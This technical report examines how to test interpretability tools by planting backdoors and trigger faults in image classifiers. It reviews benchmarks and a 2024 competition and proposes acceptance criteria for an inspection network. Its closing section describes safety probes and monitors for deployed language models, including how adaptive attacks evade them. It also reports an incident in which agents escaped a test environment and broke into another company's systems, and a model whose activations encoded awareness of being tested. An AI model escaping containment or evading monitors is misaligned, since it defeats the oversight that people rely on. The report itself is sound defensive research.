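The engineer's colleagues might predict unit 212's activations quite well and still not notice that the crack detector passes any part with a green sticker. Testing whether visualisations would reveal such a fault requires a network whose faults are already known. Nobody knows all the faults of a network in service, so researchers plant faults in test networks and see whether people or programs can find them.

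### Why a planted fault gives a right answer

A planted fault links a trigger in the input to a wrong response. In one test network, a fork in a photograph tends to make the classifier answer "cicada". The researchers know the trigger, so they can mark a guess of "fork" as right and "spoon" as wrong. Nobody can mark a label for unit 212 in the same way, because nobody knows for certain what the unit responds to.

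Casper and colleagues, who built the fork network for their 2023 benchmark of visualisation tools, argue that the task also resembles a search for unknown bugs. A test set reveals a fault only if the trigger appears in it. If no photograph in the factory's archive shows a green sticker, the detector's measured accuracy is the same with or without the sticker fault, and a search for dataset examples cannot return a sticker. But if a green patch lowers the crack score, synthesis could in principle draw one by minimising that score.

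The optimiser could also miss the fault. The "cicada" score rises with wings and legs as well as with forks. If an insect could raise the score to 30 and a fork only to 12, an optimiser maximising it would normally draw an insect.

Earlier planted-fault tests often used saliency maps and related methods. *What Do You See?* (2020), for example, tested seven explanation methods on 36 ImageNet classifiers with planted triggers and scored each method by how well the area it marked overlapped the trigger. A synthetic image is harder to score because it has no true location to compare with, so researchers need either a measure of how unusual the image is or people to interpret it.

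### Detecting a fault and locating the affected inputs

Denain and Steinhardt measured how unusual the images were. They trained 12 ResNet-50s on ImageNet as normal references, using the same settings but different random seeds, and compared them with 24 abnormal ResNet-50s of seven kinds. A good method should detect that a network is abnormal and also localise the problem, which means picking out the inputs on which it behaves abnormally.

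Their feature-visualisation method was the caricature, which imitates a layer's response to one photograph. For a photograph x and a layer ℓ, it is

argmax ⟨f_ℓ(x′), f_ℓ(x)⟩

where f_ℓ gives the layer's activations, x′ is the synthetic image and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the products. This differs from visualising one unit, so the study is only indirect evidence about a catalogue of units.

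Let z be the caricature from the network under test, and z₁ to z₁₂ the caricatures of the same photograph from the references. The anomaly score is

A = (average of d(z, z_i) over the references)/(average of d(z_i, z_j) over all pairs of references)

where d measures how different two images look, using the activations of a separate network. If the references' caricatures differ from one another by 0.40 on average and the new one differs from them by 0.50, the score is 1.25. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 photographs and seven layers, and counted a network as detected if its average exceeded that of every reference.

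The table compares caricatures with Integrated Gradients, a saliency method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

| Kind of abnormal network | Number tested | Detected by caricatures | Detected by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained against adversarial examples | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Trained on restyled images | 1 | 1 | 1 |
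| Backdoor (a hidden trigger) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Spurious cue (class number printed in the corner) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the networks in the first three rows also had noticeably lower accuracy on ordinary images, so an operator could find the problem without visualisations. The other 14 networks are a more useful test. Caricatures detected the fault in seven of them, Integrated Gradients in five, and the two methods together in ten. The spurious cue is the fault most like the factory's batch numbers, and caricatures detected it in only one of four networks.

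The perfect result on backdoors is weaker than it looks. The 50 photographs were ordinary test images without triggers, so the caricatures probably differed because of some general change in the network's features. The result also depended on which layers were used and which network computed d. No single layer detected all six backdoored networks, and two of the seven layers detected none. When Denain and Steinhardt used a different network to compute d, the average over all layers detected five of the six.

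The localisation test used 40 ordinary images and 40 on which the network behaved abnormally, such as images containing the trigger. Results were measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random abnormal image has a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and with this many images an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6 is indistinguishable from guessing.

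Caricatures mostly failed this test. Across seven layers and 14 networks, 13 of the 98 results exceeded 0.7, the level that Denain and Steinhardt considered acceptable. Ten of those 13 were for backdoors, mainly in the last two layers tested. The last layer scored between 0.69 and 0.93 on the backdoors, although it had detected none of these networks from ordinary photographs. The saliency methods did better on backdoors, always scoring at least 0.94. For missing classes, only two of the 33 results from all methods exceeded 0.7.

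A caricature test could therefore give the factory a reason to hold back a release without showing which parts the detector would misjudge. Denain and Steinhardt consider their tests easy, because the reference networks differed only in their random seeds and the localisation test supplied the abnormal images. A real auditor would have to think of stickers as a possible cause of errors before photographing any. Denain and Steinhardt conclude that failing the tests is strong evidence against a method, but passing them proves little.

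### Twelve planted faults and 1,000 participants

Casper and colleagues relied on people to interpret the images. They planted 12 faults in one ResNet-50, four of each of these kinds:

- A patch fault responds to a small picture pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face or a clownfish.
- A style fault responds to a change in the look of the whole photograph, for example when it takes on the texture of jaguar fur or wood grain.
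- A natural-feature fault responds to an ordinary object in the photograph, such as a fork, an apple or a sandwich.

Half of the patch and style faults worked only on photographs of one class. For instance, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. These faults test whether a tool can reveal a combination of features, since neither the star nor the wallet causes the error alone.

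The researchers tested nine synthesis tools. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which targeted either the output unit for the wrong answer or ten inner units that strongly influence it. For each target, they tested a Fourier version and one that used a CPPN, a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position. The fifth tool, TABOR, reconstructs planted triggers. The other four came from research on adversarial examples and look for a patch that changes the classifier's answer when pasted onto other photographs. One of these, SNAFUE, uses its synthetic patches to find similar real pictures and shows people those instead.

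For each fault, participants saw ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Ten groups of 100 people took part. Nine of the groups each saw images from a different tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine.

The best single tool led people to the right answer 49 per cent of the time on average, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' page for a later competition on the same benchmark. Neither the two Fourier versions nor TABOR showed convincing evidence of success. The four best tools were the CPPN version aimed at the output unit, SNAFUE and two tools that used an image generator. The method of drawing the image therefore mattered a great deal, even when the target was the same.

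Visualising the inner units helped less than visualising the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually detects a trigger through a pattern of activity across several units, and that images of individual units add distracting details. The engineer's catalogue of 2,048 channels may therefore be a poor place to start looking for a fault. She should first visualise the crack score in both directions, since the fault might raise or lower it.

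None of the tools helped people find the style faults. Showing the images from all nine tools together gave the best overall result, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The same study tested 16 saliency methods on photographs that already contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to mark the trigger's position better than a simple edge detector, and only occlusion, which covers parts of the photograph in turn, consistently did so. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the high backdoor scores in the study by Denain and Steinhardt, which came from comparing each saliency map with maps from 12 normal networks. A map can differ clearly from those and still be a poor guide to where the trigger is.

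### The 2024 competition

The researchers then invited others to beat the 49 per cent record. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 known faults, and 100 people answered the same kind of eight-option questions. In a separate challenge, entrants could use any means to identify the triggers of four secret natural-feature faults, with one guess for each.

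| Entry | Method | Place in the survey | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains an image generator to draw patches that change the answer | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Reconstructs a trigger, captions it and redraws it with a diffusion model | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Ranks words by how sensitive the network is to them | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Optimises pixels to activate the output unit, with weak regularisation | 4 | 3 of 4 |
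| SNAFUE | Finds real pictures that resemble adversarial patches | Not ranked | 1 of 4 |

RFLA-Gen2 set a new record. Prototype Generation is the closest of these methods to ordinary feature visualisation. Its developers found that maximising the output score tended to show the strong natural features of the class and hide the subtler trigger. They changed the objective and rewarded variety among the images, but the problem was still visible in their results. They warn that it may make their method hard to use for finding planted faults on a large scale.

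Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs prioritised words that affected the faulty network more than they affected an ordinary ImageNet network. RFLA-Gen2 looked for pairs of classes that the faulty network confused but the clean one did not. The engineer could likewise compare the crack detector with an earlier version, although that version might have the same fault.

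*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for FEUD. An evaluation team in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on planted faults, developed the method. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose the right trigger for each fault.

| Kind of fault | Percentage correct for each fault | Average |
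|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley face 82, clownfish 92, green star 45, strawberry 17 | 59 |
| Style | Jaguar 13, elephant skin 5, jellybeans 27, wood grain 5 | 12.5 |
| Natural feature | Fork 85, apple 3, sandwich 88, doughnut 76 | 63 |

Even the second-place entry averaged 45 per cent overall, below the old record. On style faults, people using its images did no better than guessing. On the apple they did worse, so the images must have pointed them towards a wrong option. The jaguar style made the network answer "Vizsla", a breed of dog. FEUD's automatic caption for that style described a dog standing in grass, so the method had apparently drawn the network's wrong answer instead of the style that caused it.

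Casper and colleagues conclude that people have rediscovered all the patch and natural-feature faults with the help of several methods, across the original benchmark and the competition. This result is encouraging for someone who can use several methods and already knows which one worked on each fault, but an auditor facing an unknown fault doesn't know whether to trust FEUD's image of a fork or its image of an apple.

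Planted-fault competitions can also use other kinds of data. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency competition in which teams had to identify triggers hidden in networks that forecast time series. Teams could use any method, so the competition provides no score for feature visualisation.

### A planted bias in a chest X-ray network

In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) applied the competition's third-placed method to medical imaging. They trained two ResNet-50s to recognise conditions on chest X-rays. For one, they selected the training data so that every patient with a collapsed lung also had a medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They trained the other on the usual data as a control.

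The method ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by how strongly each would raise the score for a collapsed lung. Medical devices were mentioned in 44 of the top 50 sentences for the biased network and in 13 of the top 50 for the clean control. Without the control, 13 sentences about devices might have looked like evidence of a fault.

This experiment also shows that a test set can hide a fault if it has the same bias as the training data. On such a test set, the biased network's AUROC for a collapsed lung was 0.81. On the ordinary test set, it was 0.68, compared with 0.73 for the control. A hospital that took its test patients from the same source as its training patients could therefore mistake the faulty network for a good one.

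The study used a research model for a real domain, which makes it more relevant to practice than another ImageNet test. But its explanations were sentences, so it doesn't show whether a synthetic X-ray would have revealed the tubes. The method also requires someone to propose a sentence to test, whereas synthesis might show a feature that nobody thought to name.

### Objections to planted-fault tests

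Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, because training tends to create an unusually strong link between a planted trigger and its response. Their patch triggers produced the intended wrong answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time. A natural fault in the crack detector might change only one decision in 20.

Results from TrojAI partly support the objection. Reese and colleagues tested automatic detectors on language models with less reliable triggers than those in the official tests. For question-answering models, the detectors' median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. For a set of larger language models, four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.0 on the official test varied widely on the weaker faults and fell roughly to chance in the worst case. These detectors didn't produce images for people to read, but the drop is a good reason to include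 weak faults in any test.

However, the strength of a fault is a poor guide to how easily people can find it. The style triggers worked 82 to 100 per cent of the time, but people could hardly find them. The four known natural-feature triggers worked only 31 to 43 per cent of the time, yet at least 76 per cent of participants identified three of them from FEUD's images. A fork is much easier to draw and name than a jaguar texture spread over a whole photograph.

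Some evidence suggests that synthesis can also find faults nobody planted. Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 and found that adding a picture of a cat could make the network mistake an envelope for a carton. SNAFUE also found working examples for all nine earlier attacks of this type that they knew of. But nobody has a full list of a network's natural faults, so these successes don't give a detection rate. When the researchers added the four planted patches to SNAFUE's candidate pictures, its top ten included the right patch for only two of the four.

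The second objection is that 12 faults in one network are a small sample. With 100 people answering each question, the score for a single fault is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. But FEUD's scores ranged from 3 to 92 per cent, so its average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. If we treat the 12 faults as a random sample of possible faults, the 95 per cent confidence interval for FEUD's average runs from about 21 to 68 per cent. Narrowing it would require testing more faults, since recruiting more participants would barely help. The ranking of two tools with averages of 45 and 49 per cent could easily change with a different set of faults.

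Multiple-choice questions also list the right answer, so a participant who would never have thought of a fork can pick it because the other seven options look less likely. If some people recognise the trigger and everyone else guesses evenly among eight options, a score of 49 per cent means that 42 per cent recognised it, since 0.42 + 0.58/8 ≈ 0.49. Real guesses aren't spread evenly, as the apple shows. Casper and colleagues suspect that some of TABOR's images, which were essentially noise, got correct answers because the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others.

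The test can also understate how useful a method would be to an engineer. The researchers chose alternatives with similar colours or meanings, so a person who correctly saw "some kind of fruit" could still miss the strawberry. FEUD's caption for the strawberry fault described a close-up of a piece of fruit with a bite taken out of it, and only 17 per cent of participants chose correctly. An engineer with the same caption might have tested a few fruits and found the fault.

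The secret faults did not have this problem because entrants had to name the triggers themselves. The results were good, but the entrants were specialists who knew that each fault existed and that its trigger was a natural object. An auditor often doesn't know whether a network has a fault at all.

Denain and Steinhardt treat failure on their tests as strong evidence against a method, while Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much failure on their benchmark should count against a tool. This difference matters less once the engineer has stated her claim. The failure on style faults counts directly against a claim that the images would have revealed a change in lighting, but a tool that reveals a third of the faults may still be worth using if she only wants ideas for further tests.

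### Clean networks and false alarms

A test for an operator needs to include clean networks as well as faulty ones, because a reader who declares every network faulty will detect every planted fault. Every question in the 2023 benchmark's survey concerned a real fault, so the benchmark could not measure false alarms.

Even specialised detectors often raise false alarms. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in one round of TrojAI, up to 40 per cent of the 552 clean models had natural weaknesses that were hard to distinguish from planted triggers, and that these caused many false positives. For example, if two species of bird differ mainly in one patch of colour, pasting that patch from one species onto an image of the other may make a classifier mistake it for the first. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports that such weaknesses are widespread in clean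 models and as dangerous as planted ones.

An answer scored as a false alarm may therefore point to a real fault. If readers say that a clean copy of the crack detector responds to oil stains, the engineer should add oil stains to real photographs and check whether the crack score changes before marking the answer wrong.

Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI experiment that shows how a control can prevent a false claim. The researchers searched a language model's sparse-autoencoder features for a planted trigger, the word "playfully". In at least some layers, texts with and without the trigger had less overlap in their active features in the faulty model than in a clean one. But the overlap also fell when the researchers compared harmless texts, so they could not conclude that the autoencoder had learned a feature for the trigger.

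### A planted-fault test for the crack detector

The engineer can combine these designs in her own test. The procedure below is engineering inference, since nobody has published such a test for a deployed inspection network. The supplier should make the faulty copies, because it has the training system and can keep them off the production line. Each copy should use the same architecture, preprocessing and ordinary training data as the deployed network.

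She first chooses faults that match her claim. All the examples in the table are invented.

| Fault in the test copy | What readers should name | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| A green sticker lowers the crack score | The sticker | It is a local object missing from the archive |
| One supplier's batch numbers raise the crack score | The printed numbers | Existing photographs contain the cue |
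| Warm lighting lowers the crack score | The lighting or overall colour | It affects the whole picture, like a style fault |
| The copy never saw cracks around bolt holes | The missing kind of crack | Caricatures detected no network with a missing class |

Before anyone makes visualisations, the supplier measures how often each fault changes a decision, so that readers aren't asked to find a fault that isn't there. The supplier also confirms that accuracy on ordinary parts has hardly changed, because otherwise a program could pick out the faulty copies by their poor accuracy. Some faults should be strong and others weak. The supplier should repeat the measurements after converting each copy to 8-bit integers, in case the conversion alters the fault.

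The clean copies need the same training as the faulty ones, apart from whatever introduces the fault. If only the faulty copies have had an extra round of training, the images may differ because of that extra round. One useful control is a copy trained with stickers on cracked and uncracked parts alike, so that stickers don't help predict the answer. If readers report a sticker fault in that copy too, they may be reacting to the presence of stickers in the images.

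Suppose there are ten faulty and ten clean copies. Someone outside the reading team labels them with random codes and doesn't reveal how many are faulty. For each copy, the team generates images of the crack score and its most influential units using settings fixed in advance, which also avoids the cost of a full catalogue for every copy. Readers then record four things in this order:

1. how confident they are, from 0 to 10, that the copy has a fault
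2. what they think triggers it, in their own words
3. which of eight possible triggers fits best, with "none of these" as an extra option
4. which of 20 new photographs the copy will misjudge

The first answer measures detection, the second and third measure identification, and the fourth measures localisation. Two colleagues who haven't seen the images should mark the written answers against rules set beforehand, for example on whether "label" counts as "sticker". A reader should see only one copy with each fault, because someone who has already found a sticker will look for it again.

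The AUROC is calculated from the confidence ratings. If three faulty copies receive ratings of 9, 6 and 4 and three clean ones receive 7, 3 and 2, the faulty copy has the higher rating in seven of the nine faulty-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. TrojAI eventually made AUROC its main measure because its earlier measure had led teams to spend a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities.

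The operator also needs the error rates at the threshold where a reader would raise an alarm. Suppose readers flag seven of the ten faulty copies and four of the ten clean ones. If one release in 20 has a fault of this kind, readers would flag 35 of the 50 faulty releases in every 1,000 and 380 of the 950 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be right. This estimate is rough because seven out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate from about 35 to 93 per cent. Setting a firm pass mark would require testing many more copies.

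Other readers should attempt the same task without synthetic images. One group could use dataset examples, and another could spend the same amount of time altering real photographs and watching the crack score. For the sticker fault, the archive must contain no stickers, because that is the situation in which synthesis should have an advantage. For the batch numbers, the archive should include them, as it does in the factory. If the group that alters photographs finds more faults in the same time, the engineer has little reason to rely on the visualisations.

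She should tune the method on one set of copies and score it on another. TrojAI kept a test set and a second holdout set hidden, because teams could gradually fit their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. Reese and colleagues report that the detectors still overfitted easily to the characteristics of a particular round.

She could add an automatic comparison based on the anomaly score, using the clean copies as references. When she scores a reference, she should leave out its distance from itself. That distance is zero, so with 12 references, including it would lower the reference's score by a twelfth and make any new clean network look more unusual than it is. Even with this correction, a new clean network would have the highest of the 13 scores about one time in 13.

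If the supplier won't train faulty copies, its maintenance records may identify older versions to test instead. Suppose last year's version rejected parts with water droplets on them and the supplier corrected this in the next release. The old version has a known fault, and the corrected one can serve as an approximate control. Readers who don't know the history can look at images from both. A few such pairs would make a small test, biased towards faults that someone had already noticed, but the faults would have arisen naturally.

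## Setting the conditions for use in operation

Even if readers find every fault that the supplier planted in test copies of the crack detector, the engineer still has to decide how much the visualisations should count when the next version is ready. That depends on how many faults the test contained, how often readers raised an alarm about a clean copy, and what she wants the images for. Images that an auditor will cite must be right much more often than images that only give her ideas to check, which can be wrong most of the time.

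### How many planted faults a test needs

Let p be the detection rate, the share of all faults of the tested kinds that readers would find. If the faults are independent, the chance of finding all n of them is pⁿ. With 12 faults and a true rate of 78 per cent, readers would find all 12 about one time in 20. A perfect score therefore shows only that the rate exceeds about 78 per cent (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.779), at 95 per cent confidence.

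To show that readers' success rate is above 90 per cent, a test needs at least 29 items, and readers must find all 29. This is the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05, since 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. A test that allows a miss has to be larger.

| Detection rate to show | Faults needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
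| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

She has to choose the column before the test. If she plans for 29 faults, misses one and then extends the test to 46, she has given the method two chances to pass, and the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If readers examine 29 clean copies and flag none, the false-alarm rate is below 10 per cent, again at 95 per cent confidence. To show that it is below 5 per cent, they would need to examine 59 clean copies and flag none.

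These figures apply only to faults like the ones in the test. A test of twelve faults might use three stickers, three printed marks, three changes of lighting and three missing kinds of crack. Finding all three faults of one kind shows only that the detection rate for that kind exceeds 37 per cent. Each fault also counts once, however many people look at it, so the engineer needs a rule for deciding whether it was found, such as "more than half of the readers named the trigger in their own words".

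Making the copies need not take much work. Casper and colleagues planted all 12 of their faults in one ResNet-50 with two further passes through the training set. For each patch or style fault, they altered about one training image in 3,000. But the network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, a drop that could reveal which copies are faulty. Putting several faults in one copy also leaves fewer copies for testing whether readers can tell a faulty network from a clean one.

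### Acceptance criteria for three uses

The criteria in this table are this report's proposal. No regulator or standards body has adopted them, and the thresholds are judgements about how serious an error would be.

| | Suggesting hypotheses to engineers | Supporting a release decision | Serving as audit evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum tests | Software check on a unit with a known answer, several random starts, and comparison with the activations of the best dataset examples | The same, plus a verified copy, the prediction test on service inputs, and 14 planted faults with no misses or 22 with one | The same, but with 29 planted faults and no misses or 46 with one. The auditor chooses the units, faults and random starts |
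| Baseline to beat | The same staff time spent on dataset examples | Dataset examples in the prediction test, and altering real photographs in the fault test | The same, plus whatever the auditor can find through queries alone |
| Permitted false alarms | Up to nine suspicions in ten | Below 10% of clean copies | Below 5% of clean copies |
| Repeat when | The weights or preprocessing change | Those change, or there is a new runtime, a new kind of input or a fault found in service | Any of those happens, the visualisation method changes, or a year has passed |

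Even for the first use, the engineer should count her false alarms. If 29 suspicions in a row prove false, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten of her suspicions is right, and she should spend the time on something else.

For a release decision, a missed fault matters more than a false alarm, because people may take a clean set of images as reassurance. Suppose one release in 20 has a fault of the tested kinds, and the method only just meets the criteria, with 80 per cent detection and 10 per cent false alarms. Out of 1,000 releases, readers would flag 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 clean ones, so about 30 per cent of alarms would be right. Ten of the 865 releases they did not flag would be faulty, so the chance of such a fault would fall from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent when readers raised no alarm. With 50 per cent detection, it would fall only to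 2.8 per cent.

An audit needs stricter limits because the auditor may have fewer chances to follow up, and because a false alarm could lead to a wrongful accusation. At this fault rate, even with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, only about half of the alarms would be right, so the auditor should confirm each one on real inputs before reporting it. Whoever controls the weights can make visualisations misleading, and Geirhos and colleagues note that dataset examples can be manipulated too, so neither can be an auditor's sole evidence.

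The baseline comparison needs its own rule, because many faults will be found by both groups or by neither, and these don't show which group is better. If the groups were equally good, each fault that only one group found would be equally likely to have been found by either. If there were five such faults, the chance that the group with images found all of them would be about 3 per cent ((1/2)⁵ = 1/32). With four, the chance would be about 6 per cent, so four faults are not quite enough.

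Few current methods look likely to pass the second or third column. People using the best single tool in the 2023 benchmark still picked the wrong trigger about half the time. An engineer who works on a narrow kind of fault might do better, but she would have to demonstrate that.

### A failed test on the production line

In this invented example, the engineer wants to use visualisations to support the release of the summer version of the crack detector. She chooses the test design that allows one missed fault, so the supplier prepares 22 copies of the detector with one fault each and 29 clean copies. One group of readers uses visualisations, and a second group spends the same time altering real photographs.

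| Kind of fault | Planted | Found with visualisations | Found by altering photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers and printed marks | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Changes of lighting | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Missing kinds of crack | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 22 | 13 | 16 |

The method had to find 21 but found 13, which shows only that its detection rate exceeds about 40 per cent. Readers with visualisations also flagged three of the 29 clean copies, and tests on real photographs confirmed that these three had nothing wrong with them. That false-alarm rate is close to the 10 per cent limit, but the true rate could be as high as 25 per cent. The method therefore fails on detection, on false alarms and against the baseline.

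The results for the 12 stickers and printed marks don't justify claiming that the method works for that category. Finding all 12 shows only that the rate is above 78 per cent, and the criterion is 80. More seriously, she would be choosing the category after seeing which one did well. If she believes the narrower claim, she can write it down and then test it on 14 new stickers and marks, along with a new set of clean copies.

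She records that the visualisations do not count as evidence in the release decision. The failed test is not evidence against the summer version, because it tested the method and used other copies. She had also visualised the summer version, and nobody had seen anything odd, but because of the failed test this no longer reassures her, especially about lighting.

So she tests lighting directly. She takes 299 cracked parts that the detector rejects under the usual lamps and photographs them again under warm ones. The detector passes nine of them, or 3 per cent. If it had rejected them all, she could have said that warm light causes a miss in fewer than 1 per cent of such parts. She holds the release until the supplier has retrained the network with varied lighting, and adds the warm-lamp test to the checks for every later version.

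The visualisations are still useful for exploration. The group using them found two stickers or marks that the other group missed, and a few suggestions that take little effort to produce may be worth having. Two finds are too few to show that the images are better than altered photographs, even for that kind of fault.

If three people in each group spend an hour on each of the 51 copies, the test takes 306 hours of reading, which costs about $18,000 at the $60 an hour assumed earlier. Many operators will reasonably decide that the answer is not worth that much. They can still use the images for suggestions and leave them out of the release file.

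### Records and repeat tests

A visualisation without a record of how someone made it is useless as evidence a year later. For each image, the engineer should keep:

- a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) of the weights, and the versions of the preprocessing and runtime
- the unit, direction or output that the image targets, and the reason for choosing it
- the method, its settings, the random start, and any reference photographs or generative prior
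- the activation of the image in the copy and, where she can measure it, in the network in service, beside that of the best dataset example
- the number of images that she made and discarded for the same target

The last item matters because readers cannot tell a typical image from the best of 50. The record should also include who chose the target.

What she has to repeat depends on what changed. This table, like the acceptance criteria, is a proposal.

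| Change | Minimum repeat |
|---|---|
| Further training from the previous weights | Run the old images through the new version, remake those whose activations changed most, and test a few new planted faults |
| Training from new random weights | Everything |
| New decoder, compression or runtime | Compare the copy with the network in service, and run the old images through the new version |
| New part, supplier or lighting | The prediction test, with new photographs |
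| New visualisation method or prior | The planted-fault test |
| A fault found in service | Check whether the existing images showed it, and add it to the planted faults |

The supplier retrains the detector four times a year. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent per retraining, the chance of at least one in a year is 34 per cent. With a rate of 5 per cent, it is 19 per cent. The staff should expect occasional false alarms, or they will learn to ignore alarms.

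Evidence can also build up over repeated tests. If the supplier plants eight new faults each quarter and readers find all of them, the engineer will have 32 of 32 after a year, which shows a detection rate above 91 per cent. This works only if the method stays the same and is equally good on each version. She would have to drop the earlier results if the supplier changed the architecture.

### Interpretability tools that developers use on deployed models

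Developers of large language models have used several tools that read activations in their deployed systems. The best documented is the activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the activations the model already produces. In its simplest form, it computes a weighted sum w·x of the activations x at each token, averages the sums over the text and flags the text if the average exceeds a threshold. People label example texts as harmful or harmless, and training on these examples finds the weights w, so nobody has to interpret individual units.

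*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect when users ask Gemini, Google's language model, for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. A probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a separate language model doing the same job. When the probe's result was uncertain, as it was for about 8 per cent of requests, the request was passed to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the model alone, but the error bars are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

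Their validation is a useful model for anyone testing an interpretability method. They shared no text between the training, validation and test sets. They set each probe's threshold on the validation set and deliberately made every test set differ from the training data, for example by using much longer texts. They also decided in advance to give a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question 2. Attacks are rare, so a monitor that often interrupts ordinary users would be unusable however many attacks it caught.

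The results show why the deliberate differences mattered. All the probes in the table had learned from short texts only.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, which looks for the highest score in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
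| MultiMax probe, which adds up the highest-scoring tokens for 20 learned patterns | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The four probes performed similarly on short texts. On long texts, the simple probe missed nearly every attack, while the MultiMax probe found them all but also flagged most of the ordinary traffic. The MultiMax probe would have ranked first in a test that measured only detection. Training on long texts also fixed the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

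Even the selected probe missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement for its Claude models. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier combined with a probe. The system adds about 1 per cent to the computation required, compared with 23.7 per cent for its predecessor. In a month of live traffic, it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to bypass it and found one high-risk vulnerability. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper behind the post, the system uses a fortieth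 of the computation needed by a version in which the stronger classifier reads everything.

Feature visualisation lacks a figure like the refusal rate, which is a false-alarm rate measured on a system in service. However, the developer measured it on its own product, and one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is not a detection rate, because the attempts were not a random sample of possible attacks. In 2025, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog urged similar caution about an earlier set of classifiers that needed little computation. The best slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25 per cent to computing costs, but the post advised testing against adaptive attackers before taking the figures at face value.

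OpenAI also uses probes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, as the first layer of a system that monitors its models in training and testing. Other models then review the reasoning and actions behind an alert, and people decide what to do. OpenAI tested the new system on the records of an incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The engineer can run the same kind of test on old versions of the crack detector that had known faults. But a single success like OpenAI's shows only that the detection rate exceeds 5 per cent, and OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong when it ran the test.

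Developers use other tools to investigate a model before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, lists activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations), attribution graphs (maps of how features influence one another and the output) and sparse-autoencoder features. Another Anthropic system card includes monitoring feature activations among its follow-up investigations of deception.

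A tool that describes activations in words is the closest in purpose to a catalogue of unit images. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model's activations sometimes encoded that it was being tested when its output did not mention it. The researchers checked the findings by other means, such as changing the prompt. They also tested the tool on a model with a deliberately planted problem, and automated investigators did better with the tool than without it. This is close to the procedure proposed here for images, which also uses exploratory findings, separate confirmation and a planted fault.

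Google and Anthropic describe probes that work on text. As expected, their developers did not use synthetic images, but they did not use the textual equivalent either. They did use plenty of synthetic text as training and test data, including invented conversations and rewritten attacks, but this is not feature visualisation. The three methods in the Opus 4.6 card also work from the activations that real or test inputs produce.

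This fits a wider change of priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems with measurable progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, partly because the written reasoning of newer models may reveal less of what they are doing. Both teams have chosen tools that they can score on a task, though neither says that visualising features is worthless.

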